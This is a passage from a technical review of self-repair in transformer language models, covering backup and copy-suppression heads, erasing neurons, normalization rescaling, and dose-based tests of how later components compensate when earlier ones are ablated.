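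where $e$ is the amount by which that prompt departs from the line. If direct effects vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the predictable part of the total effect has a standard deviation of 0.3. A fit of 92% means that $e$ has a standard deviation of about 0.21. The direct effect would then account for only about 68% of the variance in the total effect. The compensation cancels most of the part that can be predicted and leaves the error as large as it was.

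Layer 23 is also the best case of the 32 layers, and McGrath and colleagues measured the fit on the same prompts they used to fit the line. Averaging over the 15 replacement prompts hid the differences between them.

The problem is worse for a single head. If a head contributes 0.5 logits on each of three tokens, and repair is 0.7, 0.3 and −0.1, removing the head changes the logits by +0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. The average repair is 0.3, so the average change is −0.2. Predicting that average for every token gives the wrong direction for the first token and only a third of the drop for the last. The averages would still help predict the mean effect of removing that head over many similar tokens, if someone had already measured them for that head.

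### Newer and larger models

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the amount of compensation depends on model size. They used six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, and the same type of sentence that revealed the name movers. Removing the same number of heads would damage each model by a different amount, so they instead zeroed the heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name until each model's lost direct contribution was close to a shared target of about 0.86 logits. Where removing whole heads overshot the target, they scaled down the last head's output instead. They chose the heads and the scaling on 1,000 sentences and measured the results on 2,000 new ones. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

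| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the margin | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models did slightly better on this task without the heads than with them, while the three larger ones restored less than half of the loss. Compensation dropped between 1.4B and 2.8B rather than declining steadily with size. There is only one trained model of each size, so part of the pattern may be specific to these six.

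Even neighboring models in the family compensated differently. In Pythia-410M, about two thirds of the restored amount came from heads that suppressed the right answer less after the ablation. In the 1B and 1.4B models, almost all of it came from other attention heads that contributed more.

The larger models still responded to the ablation. In the 12B model, the combined contribution of the other attention heads rose by only 0.07 logits, but the margin fell by a further 0.30 when Gupta and colleagues held 34 of the responding heads at their outputs from the intact model. They suggest that changes in other heads may partly cancel the helpful changes, but they did not test this.

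Rounding the heads' weights to 4-bit numbers instead of removing the heads gave similar results. The fraction of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 0.55 in Pythia-410M to 0.91 in Pythia-12B. In OPT, another model family, it rose from 0.41 at 125 million parameters to 0.98 at 6.7 billion.

Pythia-6.9B restored about a third of its loss, while the similarly sized Chinchilla model restored about 70% in its middle layers, so neither figure would have been a good estimate of the other. The cause of the gap is unclear because the Pythia experiment zeroed name-retrieving heads, while the Chinchilla experiment replaced whole layers during factual recall.

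One recent result seems to show the opposite effect of model size. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from several models and measured how much of the gain from repeated text disappeared. The loss was as high as 63.7%, but it was smallest in GPT-2 Large (3.6%) and GPT-2 Medium (4.7%), which the paper treats as extreme cases of compensation. GPT-2 Large has 720 heads, so the small loss from removing five may reflect redundancy rather than repair. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the removed contribution and matching it across models.

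*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey of recent model families, began by comparing what neighboring layers write to the residual stream during normal operation, with nothing removed. It measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites, on about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In five of seven families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tended to point partly opposite to that of the layer just before it. The average similarity between neighbors was about −0.2, and it reached −0.4 in places. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each model.

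In OLMo 7B, the opposition was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear after 21%. It also depended on the earlier layer's output. When Patrawala and colleagues removed that output from the next layer's input, the next layer could begin to write in the same direction as the removed output, most strongly in the early layers.

These measurements concern the direction of a layer's whole output, not an answer's logit, so they give no percentage of repair. They suggest that in most current model families, removing a layer also removes some opposition from neighboring layers. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern, but Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in GPT-2, so opposition between neighboring layers cannot be the only source of self-repair.

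Repair can also change within one model with further training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied Rushing and Nanda's measure to name mover 9.9 while fine-tuning a model on the name task. Repair of that head grew steadily, then shifted abruptly. The paper presents this as an initial investigation and suggests, but does not test, that the number of backup heads had grown. If the result holds more widely, a repair rate measured in the original model would no longer be accurate after fine-tuning.

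### Why rankings survive better than sizes

The case that Rushing and Nanda make for still using removals to identify important components rests on how unequal those components are.

If a head contributes 2 logits and later components restore 70% of that contribution, removing the head still lowers the logit by 0.6. That is 30 times the effect of removing a typical head that contributes 0.02 logits, with no repair. A researcher who ranks heads by this effect would still find the large head but would underestimate its contribution by a factor of more than three.

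*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), a study of how language models produce words they have been told to avoid, found one such lopsided distribution. Of the more than 1,000 heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct, the vast majority had essentially no effect on whether the model produced the forbidden word, and a few had effects of up to 4 logits in either direction. This supports the premise, though a head whose removal the model fully compensates for would also appear to have no effect.

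*HydraHead* (2026), a later study of how heads specialize, accounts for this limitation by using scores for individual heads only to rank them. It warns that backup heads distort the size of the loss from removing a single head. It then removes the selected heads to check that they matter.

The argument fails where repair is complete or excessive, which Rushing and Nanda note can happen on narrow types of text. The name task is an example, since ranking heads by loss would place GPT-2 Small's three name movers below their eight backups.

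Rushing and Nanda also warn that a cutoff can misjudge borderline components. If one head contributes 0.3 logits with 80% repair and another contributes 0.1 with none, removing the first lowers the output by 0.06 logits and removing the second lowers it by 0.1, so a cutoff between those values keeps the weaker head and drops the stronger one. McGrath and colleagues think more important components are more likely to be robust to removal, which is a reason to expect such errors among the heads that matter most. They were building an automated search that removes components repeatedly, and they concluded that ranking by total effect would misrepresent how the intact model works. Because compensation is usually incomplete, they expected such a search to still have some signal.

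## Components that erase, and the part played by normalization

The surveys measured how much compensation occurs, and other experiments have traced some of it to particular parts of a model. Certain attention heads lower the score of a word that the model is about to repeat, certain neurons counteract an earlier head's output, and the final normalization rescales what remains in the residual stream. In all three cases, removing a component lowers the answer's logit less than expected, even though no other component has taken over its function.

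### A head that suppresses copying

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small is one of the two negative name movers, the heads in the IOI circuit that lower the logit of the name they attend to. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied this head on ordinary web text and concluded that opposing the right name is one case of a more general behavior. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". Copy suppression takes three steps:

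1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, here "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from the last token back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

Lowering "love" leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the model was predicting when the head acted. This technique multiplies the residual stream at that layer by the final matrix, as if the model ended there.

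The 5% of predictions on which the head had the largest effect account for about half of its benefit to the model. In 80% of a sample of these, all three steps were visible. A token from the text was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, it was one of the two tokens that the head attended to most, and it was one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most. In one case, the text was about Adobe users with easy-to-guess passwords, and the head lowered the logit for "Adobe" where the next word was "passwords".

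McDougall and colleagues found the same behavior in the head's weights, without using any text. They computed what the head would write if it attended to only one token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten the head suppressed most. They also computed where the head would attend if the residual stream contained only a prediction of one token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was an earlier copy of that token.

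To estimate how much of the head's behavior this explains, they stripped out everything else. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of those they kept only the part that lowered that same token. They then compared the damage from this with the damage from removing the head's direct effect entirely:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

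Here $D$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The result was 76.9%.

The share of the head's effect that the procedure preserved depends on the measure. It was 82% using the average change in prediction error instead of KL divergence, but only 45% using the average size of that change, ignoring its sign. The same procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a high score is not unique to copy suppression. A stricter test recomputed the head's attention using only the part of the stream that directly predicts each earlier token. This preserved 25% of the effect, or 61% after allowing for related words such as plurals and fitting a correction for each token. Copy suppression is clearly the head's main role, but the evidence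 is weaker on when the head acts and how strongly.

The head's average benefit also hides large differences between predictions. It made the prediction worse almost as often as it made it better.

### Why removing the name movers weakens suppression

In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers in layer 9 copy "Mary" into the residual stream at the last token. By layer 10, "Mary" is a strong prediction that also appears earlier in the text, so head 10.7 attends to it and lowers its logit. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, does the same a layer later. Neither head lowers the logit enough to change the model's answer.

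Without the name movers, the stream no longer favors "Mary" in this way. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers with values from sentences containing three unrelated names. Head 10.7 then attended to "Mary" only 0.08 more than to the first "John" on average, and head 11.10 only 0.0006 more. A head that attends equally to both names lowers both logits about equally, so the margin stays nearly unchanged. Knocking out the name movers therefore removes both their support for "Mary" and most of the suppression that this support had caused.

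In the original knockout, head 10.7 went further and began to support "Mary". A suppressor could do this while still suppressing the names it attends to, if it attended slightly more to "John" than to "Mary" and so lowered the logit for "John" more.

McDougall and colleagues then calculated how much of the total repair came from the two negative heads. For each later component $c$, they measured its contribution to the margin before the knockout ($x_c$) and after it ($y_c$), and divided its change by the sum of all the changes:

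$$\text{share of repair} = \frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the self-repair that came from components, which excludes any contribution from normalization. This share was measured in one model on one type of sentence.

Gupta and colleagues reported that in GPT-2 XL, weaker suppression restored 0.32 logits, and other heads and MLP layers restored 0.51. Weaker suppression therefore made up the same proportion of the total, 39%. The match is partly luck, because the proportion changes with the size of the removal. When Gupta and colleagues zeroed twenty or more heads, the other components restored at least twice as much as weaker suppression did.

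The two negative heads also compensate for each other. If 10.7 is removed, the input to 11.10 still strongly predicts "Mary", so 11.10 suppresses it more. Removing one negative head therefore understates how much that head lowers the answer's logit, for the same reason that removing a name mover understates how much it raises it.

### How backup heads differ from suppressors

The other large part of the repair comes from the backup heads, which respond to the name movers in the opposite way from the negative heads. McDougall and colleagues multiplied the weights that determine what a name mover writes by the weights that determine where a later head attends, using 141 names from the vocabulary. They found that when a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend more to that name and the backup heads attend less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads attend less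 to "Mary" and lower its logit less, while the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit more. Both changes help restore the margin.

The two groups also respond to different parts of the name movers' output. One part lies along the direction in the stream that directly raises the logit of "Mary", and the rest lies at right angles to it. Removing the "Mary" direction from the signal that the backup heads received hardly changed what most of them contributed. Something in the rest of the name movers' output must therefore suppress the backup heads, but McDougall and colleagues did not identify it.

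Adding multiples of the output of head 9.9, one of the name movers, to the stream from which the later heads compute their attention gave a similar result. Larger multiples made the negative heads attend more to "Mary", and so did larger multiples of only the part along the "Mary" direction. That part did not reliably make the backup heads attend less.

The direct prediction also only partly explains the negative heads. When McDougall and colleagues split the score that makes head 10.7 prefer "Mary" to "John", the part perpendicular to the "Mary" direction contributed slightly more than the part along it.

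Rushing and Nanda added a head's output back into the stream that the same head reads, then ran the model again. Some heads contributed less, including head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium, whose contribution fell in proportion to the amount added. This fits their suggestion that name movers remove the signal that a name still needs moving. But other heads contributed more when they read their own output, and some showed a mixture of both, so this pattern cannot be a general rule.

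### How much suppression there is to release

A backup head's response is hard to know before the removal, but a suppressing head already lowers the margin in the intact model. Gupta and colleagues use the term "standing suppression" for the amount that the suppressing heads subtract from the margin. In GPT-2 XL it was 0.41 logits, about 9% of the margin, and zeroing the ten retrieval heads released more than three quarters of it. Standing suppression roughly limits how much compensation can come from reduced suppression, and researchers can measure it before removing anything. The limit is approximate because a suppressing head can end up supporting the answer, as head 10.7 did.

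The same measurement helps explain why smaller Pythia models repaired more of their loss. Standing suppression was about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M, a quarter of the margin, but only 0.2 logits in Pythia-12B, 5% of the margin. Gupta and colleagues compared the models at a lost contribution of 0.5 logits, interpolating between the sets of heads they had zeroed. At that point, the drop in suppression offset 73% of the loss in the 410M model but just over 10% in the 12B model.

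They suggest that smaller models overshoot. In the four smaller models, the logit lens showed a margin that rose above its final value partway through the layers and then fell, as if later heads were reducing an overconfident prediction. In the 6.9B and 12B models, the margin was largest at the output. They also examined four of the models at several points in training, and suppression broadly rose and fell with the size of the overshoot. That fits their explanation, but they did not change one to see whether the other changed too.

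Other heads behave like head 10.7, though the evidence from other models is thinner. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads whose weights most clearly matched the copy-suppression pattern were among the three that most opposed the right name. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models. Those models were trained without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues proposed as the explanation for the repair, cannot account for all of it. In text made of repeated random tokens, head 10.7 did more than any other head to suppress the token that an induction head would predict. Similar heads oppose the right answer in in-context learning.

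*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) discusses a narrower interpretation of such heads, that they help a model state facts by suppressing false statements copied from the prompt. If head 10.7 suppresses copying in general, as this evidence suggests, it should also suppress true statements copied from the prompt. Its effect on a new task would then depend on whether the prompt contains the right answer.

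### Neurons that write against a head

Erasure also occurs in MLP layers. Suppose a head adds $x = 0.5$ to the correct token's logit and a later neuron responds by adding $-0.7x = -0.35$. If ablating the head also removes this response, the logit falls by only 0.15 and self-repair is 0.35. If the response shrinks to −0.20 instead, the logit falls by 0.35 and self-repair is 0.15.

McGrath and colleagues had seen this pattern in whole MLP layers, which opposed the answer less after an earlier layer was removed. An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so Rushing and Nanda could divide the change in that output among individual neurons. They replaced the output of Pythia-160M's head 10.11, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and kept the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each of these tokens, they picked out the neuron that repaired the most.

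On most of these tokens, that neuron lowered the correct token's logit less after the ablation than before, which is anti-erasure. Choosing the neuron with the largest rise favors neurons that started low, but the chosen neuron could also have risen from zero to a positive value, and on most tokens it did not.

The MLP layer as a whole was usually raising the right token's logit on the same tokens. A researcher who measured only the layer would see it raise that logit more, which looks like backup, although much of the change came from neurons that had stopped lowering it. Whether the repair is classed as backup or anti-erasure therefore depends partly on the size of the component measured.

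A few neurons account for much of the repair. Rushing and Nanda took one late head with a large average direct effect in each of four models, kept the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest, and ranked the neurons in the last MLP layer by how much each one repaired. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in that layer. When they replaced head 30.8, the neuron that repaired the most on a given token, which could differ between tokens, made up for 10% of the head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens.

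Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer barely responded, while the other 40% made small changes in both directions that largely canceled out. In one model, the top 1,000 neurons accounted for only about half of the total change, counting rises and falls alike. The top few neurons could appear to explain more than the layer's entire repair, because declines in other neurons offset part of their gains. Rushing and Nanda chose not to give a single figure for the neurons' share because small changes in the setup could easily alter it. They were also less certain that the leading neurons in Llama-7B were erasers, because on average only the top one had been lowering the right token's logit.

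The neurons responsible also differ between prompts. For each of the tokens where the model compensated most for the removal of head 10.11, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that contributed most to the repair. No neuron appeared in more than 16% of these lists. The same neurons often recurred within a single prompt, which suggests that different neurons oppose different kinds of prediction. Rushing and Nanda connect this with earlier work on suppression neurons, which lower the probability of groups of related tokens.

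Anti-erasure by neurons is harder to predict than copy suppression. The two negative heads in GPT-2 Small act on most words, so their contribution can be measured once and used for many prompts of the same type. But a list of erasing neurons compiled from one set of prompts would miss many of the neurons that matter on another.

### How rescaling restores a logit

Some repair happens even when no later head or neuron changes its output. Removing a head changes the length of the final vector, so normalization rescales every other component's contribution.

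In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP in each layer run side by side, so nothing follows a head in the last layer except normalization. Let $r$ be the final vector, $w$ the direction that raises the right token's logit, and $S$ and $S'$ the normalization scales, which are proportional to the vector's length, before and after the ablation. If the ablation changes the head's output by $\Delta h$, then

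$$\text{logit} = \frac{r \cdot w}{S} \qquad\qquad \text{logit}' = \frac{(r + \Delta h) \cdot w}{S'}$$

Subtracting the first from the second, and using $\Delta\text{DE} = \Delta h \cdot w / S$ for the change in the head's direct effect, gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The first term is the effect of rescaling everything the model had already computed. The second is the lost contribution, also rescaled. Rushing and Nanda shift the logits to average zero over the vocabulary, so a logit of 15 means 15 above the average.

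Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, so the scale has shrunk by about 2%. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = +0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so normalization offsets 0.29, or 58%, of the lost direct effect. A small change in scale has a large effect because it acts on the entire logit, which is 30 times as large as the head's contribution.

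The repair looks much smaller when measured on the margin. Suppose a wrong token has a logit of 10 and the head does not affect it directly. Rescaling raises that logit by 0.20, so the margin falls from 5 to 4.59, and normalization has made up only 0.09 of the 0.5. Measuring the margin instead of the logit can therefore change normalization's apparent share by a factor of three, even with the same model, head and scale.

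Normalization can repair a loss only if $S'$ is smaller than $S$, which means the vector must become shorter. According to Rushing and Nanda, this likely happens because a model's components tend to write in similar directions. If a head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream, and a replacement output from an unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way and restore the length. The shortening should be most common where the head strongly supports the right token, because other components probably support that token too.

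They checked this for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, which they chose because it showed the effect well. They ablated it across 1 million tokens and kept the 2% on which its direct effect was largest. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on nearly all of them, but the proportion depended on the replacement:

| Replacement for the head's output | Tokens with $S/S'$ above 1 |
|---|---|
| Output on unrelated text (resample ablation) | 90.66% |
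| Average output (mean ablation) | 98.75% |
| Zeros (zero ablation) | 100% |

Zero ablation can shorten the vector a great deal. Zeroing another head in the last layer of the same model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. Only normalization could have caused this, because no other component came after the head. Zeroing does not always have such an extreme effect. For at least one head in GPT-2 Small, all three replacements changed the scale by similar amounts.

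### Why estimates of normalization's share differ

Rushing and Nanda estimated how much self-repair comes from normalization in several model families by subtracting the changes in later components' direct effects from the total self-repair. On the tokens where each head mattered most, the remainder averaged around 30% of the head's direct effect in many layers.

Their paper also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, but the calculation divides by the direct effect. For example, if the model repairs half of a head's direct effect and normalization supplies 30% of the direct effect, normalization accounts for 60% of the repair. Because the average also relies on capped percentages, Rushing and Nanda treat it as a rough indication that normalization contributes to self-repair.

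Ahmad and colleagues found a much lower figure in an October 2026 audit of experiments on whether models judge simple statements to be true or false. They weakened and then reversed the signal in one or two important neurons, instead of deleting them, and measured how a later neuron's contribution changed. Across the three model families they audited, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of that change, and in half of the cases it would have pushed the contribution in the wrong direction.

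The largest share came from a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B. It lowered the margin by 2.86 before the intervention and raised it by 4.08 under the strongest intervention, a change of 6.94. The scale ratio was 0.89 because the final vector had become longer. Multiplying −2.86 by 0.89 moves it toward zero by 0.31, which is 4.5% of the change. Rescaling also could not have changed the sign of the neuron's contribution, because the scale ratio is positive.

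Two differences in how the 4.5% and the 30% were measured could account for most of the gap between them. First, deleting a head tends to shorten the final vector, whereas reversing a signal replaces it with a new, sometimes larger one and can lengthen the vector. Ahmad and colleagues say their audit does not carry over to deletion, where they regard the effect of normalization as real. Second, their audit measures the effect of rescaling on a single neuron's contribution, while Rushing and Nanda's figure includes its effect on the whole logit. With a ratio of 1.02, a logit of 15 gains 0.30, but a neuron contributing −2.86 changes by only −0.06.

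Other deletion experiments give intermediate figures. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, normalization supplied about 14% of the repair. Its contribution never exceeded 0.21 logits, and it turned slightly negative once they had zeroed more than about 140 heads. They measured a margin between logits, which gains less from rescaling than a single logit does.

Gong and colleagues tested whether normalization could explain why the backup heads' ablation effects grow once the name movers are removed. They repeated the ablations with the normalization scales held at their values from the intact run. The eight backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero.

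As a result, the backups stood out more clearly. The probability that a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Rescaling had made many heads look more important after the knockout, including heads that played no part in the repair.

| Study | Intervention | What normalization's effect is divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Replace one head's output | The head's direct effect on a logit | About 30%, after capping |
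| Gong and colleagues | Zero three name movers | Growth in the backup heads' ablation effects | About 20% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Zero ten name-retrieving heads | Total repair of the margin | About 14% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Weaken or reverse a neuron's signal | Change in a later neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% |

The four percentages have different denominators, so they do not contradict one another, and none is the share for self-repair in general. The 20% is especially hard to compare with the rest because Gong and colleagues measure growth by the squared size of the change in the model's outputs.

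Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization scale fixed. Fixing the scale helps identify which components respond to a removal, as the backup-head test shows, but it is a poor way to predict the damaged model's output, because the real model still rescales its final vector. In the worked example, a forecast with the scale fixed would give a logit drop of 0.5, while the actual drop would be 0.21.

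## Whether models react to damage or were already pushing back

Removing the name movers makes the suppressors lower the correct answer's score less and the backup heads raise it more. Researchers found both changes by comparing an intact run with one that had components removed. With only these two conditions, they cannot tell whether a later component switched on when it lost its usual input or had been responding in proportion to that input all along.

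### Four explanations

Training might make a model robust to component failures, and Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout has this effect. Even without dropout, a component may work poorly on some of the training text, and training would then favor other components that compensate for it. If this is right, models should contain spare components that contribute little until another component fails, and dropout should produce more of them.

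Rushing and Nanda used iterative inference to explain the backup heads. If this account is right, later layers should respond to anything that makes the draft answer in the residual stream worse, whichever component caused the error.

Self-repair might also be a side effect of the experiments. Removing a component can put the residual stream into a state that no text would produce, and training never shaped how later components respond to such states. If so, their response should vary a great deal with the value the researcher substitutes for the component's output, and it should disappear when the disturbance is one that occurs in normal use.

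The fourth explanation is a fixed opposition, in which a later component always erases the same proportion of an earlier component's signal. If so, the opposition should be measurable before any component is removed and should shrink steadily as the earlier signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues defend this view, and their October 2026 paper contains the most direct test of it.

These explanations overlap. A layer that corrects errors would also lower an overconfident intermediate prediction in an intact model, so opposition before any damage is compatible with iterative inference. It is harder to reconcile with spare components that become active only after a failure.

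### Replacing deletion with a dose

Ahmad and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model read short factual statements and judged whether each was true or false. Every true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in one fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. They kept only the pairs in which a model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. Their margin is the average logit of the correct verdict's spellings ("True", "true" and so on) minus the average logit of the wrong verdict's spellings.

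One neuron in Llama, and two in each of the other three models, accounted for about half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. They first noticed the core because its activations (the numbers that scale each neuron's output) separated true from false statements most sharply. When they replaced the core's activations with those from the partner statement, the margin fell by between 52.7% and 56.6%. In Qwen, the combined margin on a true statement and its false partner fell from 18.76 to 8.46 logits. The average margin still favored the right verdict in all four models.

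Instead of only swapping or deleting the core's signal, they varied it by degrees. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is $m = (a + a')/2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = a' - a$. A dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

At $\lambda = +1$ the neuron keeps its normal activation, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the activation from the partner, which points to the opposite verdict. At $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between the two, so it gives no information about which statement the model is reading. The doses were +1, +½, 0, −½ and −1, and then −3, −5 and −7, which push the neuron well beyond its value for the opposite verdict.

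Any replacement value $v$ corresponds to some dose, which follows from solving the same equation for $\lambda$:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

The usual ablations therefore all fall somewhere on this scale, but the researcher does not choose where. The activations in this table are invented, and the results are calculated from them with the formula. The input is the true statement, and the average activation over the reference set is 2.4 in both rows.

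| Activations (true / false) | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample, from a true statement with activation 3 | Resample, from a false statement with activation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 1 | −2 | +0.4 | +1 | −1 |
| 2.1 / 1.9 | −20 | +4 | +10 | −10 |

In the first row, zero ablation goes past the opposite verdict, mean ablation removes a little over half of the usual difference from the midpoint, and one of the two resample ablations changes nothing. The second pair has the same midpoint but a tenth of the contrast, so the same replacements count as ten times the dose. For this pair, mean ablation quadruples the signal instead of removing it.

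Real pairs behave similarly. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference set has equal numbers of true and false statements, but doses on individual pairs reached 5.1 in either direction. Resample ablation with replacements from the same task gave doses of roughly +1 or −1 with about equal probability. If the replacements come from unrelated text, the average dose depends on the neuron's typical activation in that text, and a neuron that is usually near zero there gets roughly a zero ablation with added noise.

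### Contribution in the altered model

To find out how a later component responds, Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution to the margin separately at each dose:

1. They ran the model on a statement with the core set to dose $\lambda$ and recorded the margin.
2. They ran it on the partner statement with the core at the same dose and recorded the later component's activation.
3. They ran the original statement again with the core still at that dose, but gave the later component the activation from step 2.

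The contribution is the margin from step 1 minus the margin from step 3. It is positive if the component supports the right verdict and negative if the component opposes that verdict. This is a total effect rather than a direct one. Both margins come from a model with the same altered core, so the core's effect on the margin largely cancels.

The dose also sets how different the core looks on the two statements. With activations of 3 and 1, a dose of ½ sets the core to 2.5 on the true statement and 1.5 on the false one, and a dose of 0 sets it to 2 on both. A later component that reads the core in a simple proportional way would therefore see a difference that shrinks in step with the dose, plus any difference that reaches it by other routes. That leads to a straight line:

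$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \text{gain} \times \lambda$$

Here "own" is what a component contributes when the core no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones, and the gain is how strongly the component's contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues let "own" differ between true and false statements but use one gain for both. They call a component with a positive gain a relay, because it passes on the core's signal and loses it when the core does. A component with a negative gain is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

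One neuron in Qwen's last layer has a fitted "own" value of −1.79 and a gain of −1.16. In the intact model, the law predicts a contribution of −2.95, and the measured values were −2.86 on true statements and −2.88 on false ones. At a dose of 0, the predicted contribution is −1.79, so the neuron still opposes the verdict, but by 1.16 logits less. A researcher who compared only the intact and altered models would record this difference as 1.16 logits of compensation, although the neuron depends on the core in the same way at every dose. At a dose of −1, the law predicts −0.63, and the measured values were about −0.5.

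### How well the law held

Ahmad and colleagues chose which later components to test using only the models' weights. They listed components whose output raises or lowers the logits of words about truth, such as "true", "wrong" or "fake", in English or other languages. Most were neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or directions taken from weight matrices. They fixed the list before testing any dose. The core could reach 81 of the listed components.

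They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them on new runs at +½ and −½. The last column gives the share of variance the lines explained in the new runs.

| Model | Reachable components | Reliable gain | Counterweights | Relays | R² on new doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
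| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| **All** | **81** | **68** | **52** | **16** | |

Ahmad and colleagues say that these 68 components follow the law. They counted a component if its gain differed reliably from zero, which does not show that its response is a straight line. The evidence for straight lines comes from the new doses, where the lines' predictions had a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of the other 13 components, seven had gains close to zero and six narrowly missed the cutoff.

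The responses curve slightly, so the fitted lines are an approximation. Drawing a straight segment between the measured points on either side of a new dose predicted the response at that dose with about a quarter of the fitted lines' squared error. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not favor a straight line over other smooth curves. They also report that adding a curved term changed the gains by less than their standard errors. This is weak evidence that the responses are straight, because with doses spaced evenly on both sides of zero, a curved term would barely change the fitted slope even if the response were strongly curved.

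The R² values mostly reflect the components with the largest responses, and even some of these can be poorly predicted. For one such Mistral neuron, with a gain of −0.21, the line fit well at the three original doses but predicted the response at the new doses no better than the neuron's average response did.

Compensation can also be small when the fit is good. The largest gain in Llama was only −0.03 logits, so its 18 counterweights could do very little. In Gemma, a single neuron had a much larger effect. When the core had the partner's activations, that neuron made up for 17% of the margin lost to the swap on true statements and 25% on false ones.

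The opposition from these components fell at every step as the core was weakened, even when the weakening was small and left the core mostly intact. This is evidence against a mechanism triggered by damage, which would stay at its resting level until the core's signal was nearly gone and then rise.

At strong negative doses, many counterweights switched from pushing against the right verdict to pushing toward it. Some of this change is expected even without a backup taking over, because below 0 the core pushes toward the wrong verdict. A component that always pushes against the core will then push toward the right one, even if it has no information of its own about the statement. Of the 53 components whose contribution changed sign somewhere on the scale, 32 did so only below −1, where the core's activation is more extreme than on either statement.

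The gains also correlate with a property of the weights. A component can respond to the core directly only if it reads the direction that the core writes to. Ahmad and colleagues scored this alignment for each component against 2,000 random components from the same layer, and the rank correlation between the score and the size of the gain ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the models. The score can rank components by how strongly they depend on the core, but it cannot predict how large a gain is or whether the component is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates with a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as with the gain, so it is not specific to compensation.

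### The same test on the name movers

Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the components in those four models themselves, so they repeated the test on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had already assigned the heads their roles. They treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and paired each sentence with a version with the two names swapped. At −1, the name movers therefore behave as if "John" were the right answer. Ten of the circuit's heads are in layers 10 and 11, where the core can affect them.

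Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the main copy suppressor, had the largest gain, −0.89, which was seven times the next largest, that of backup head 11.2. None of the twelve circuit heads that the core cannot reach passed the same test.

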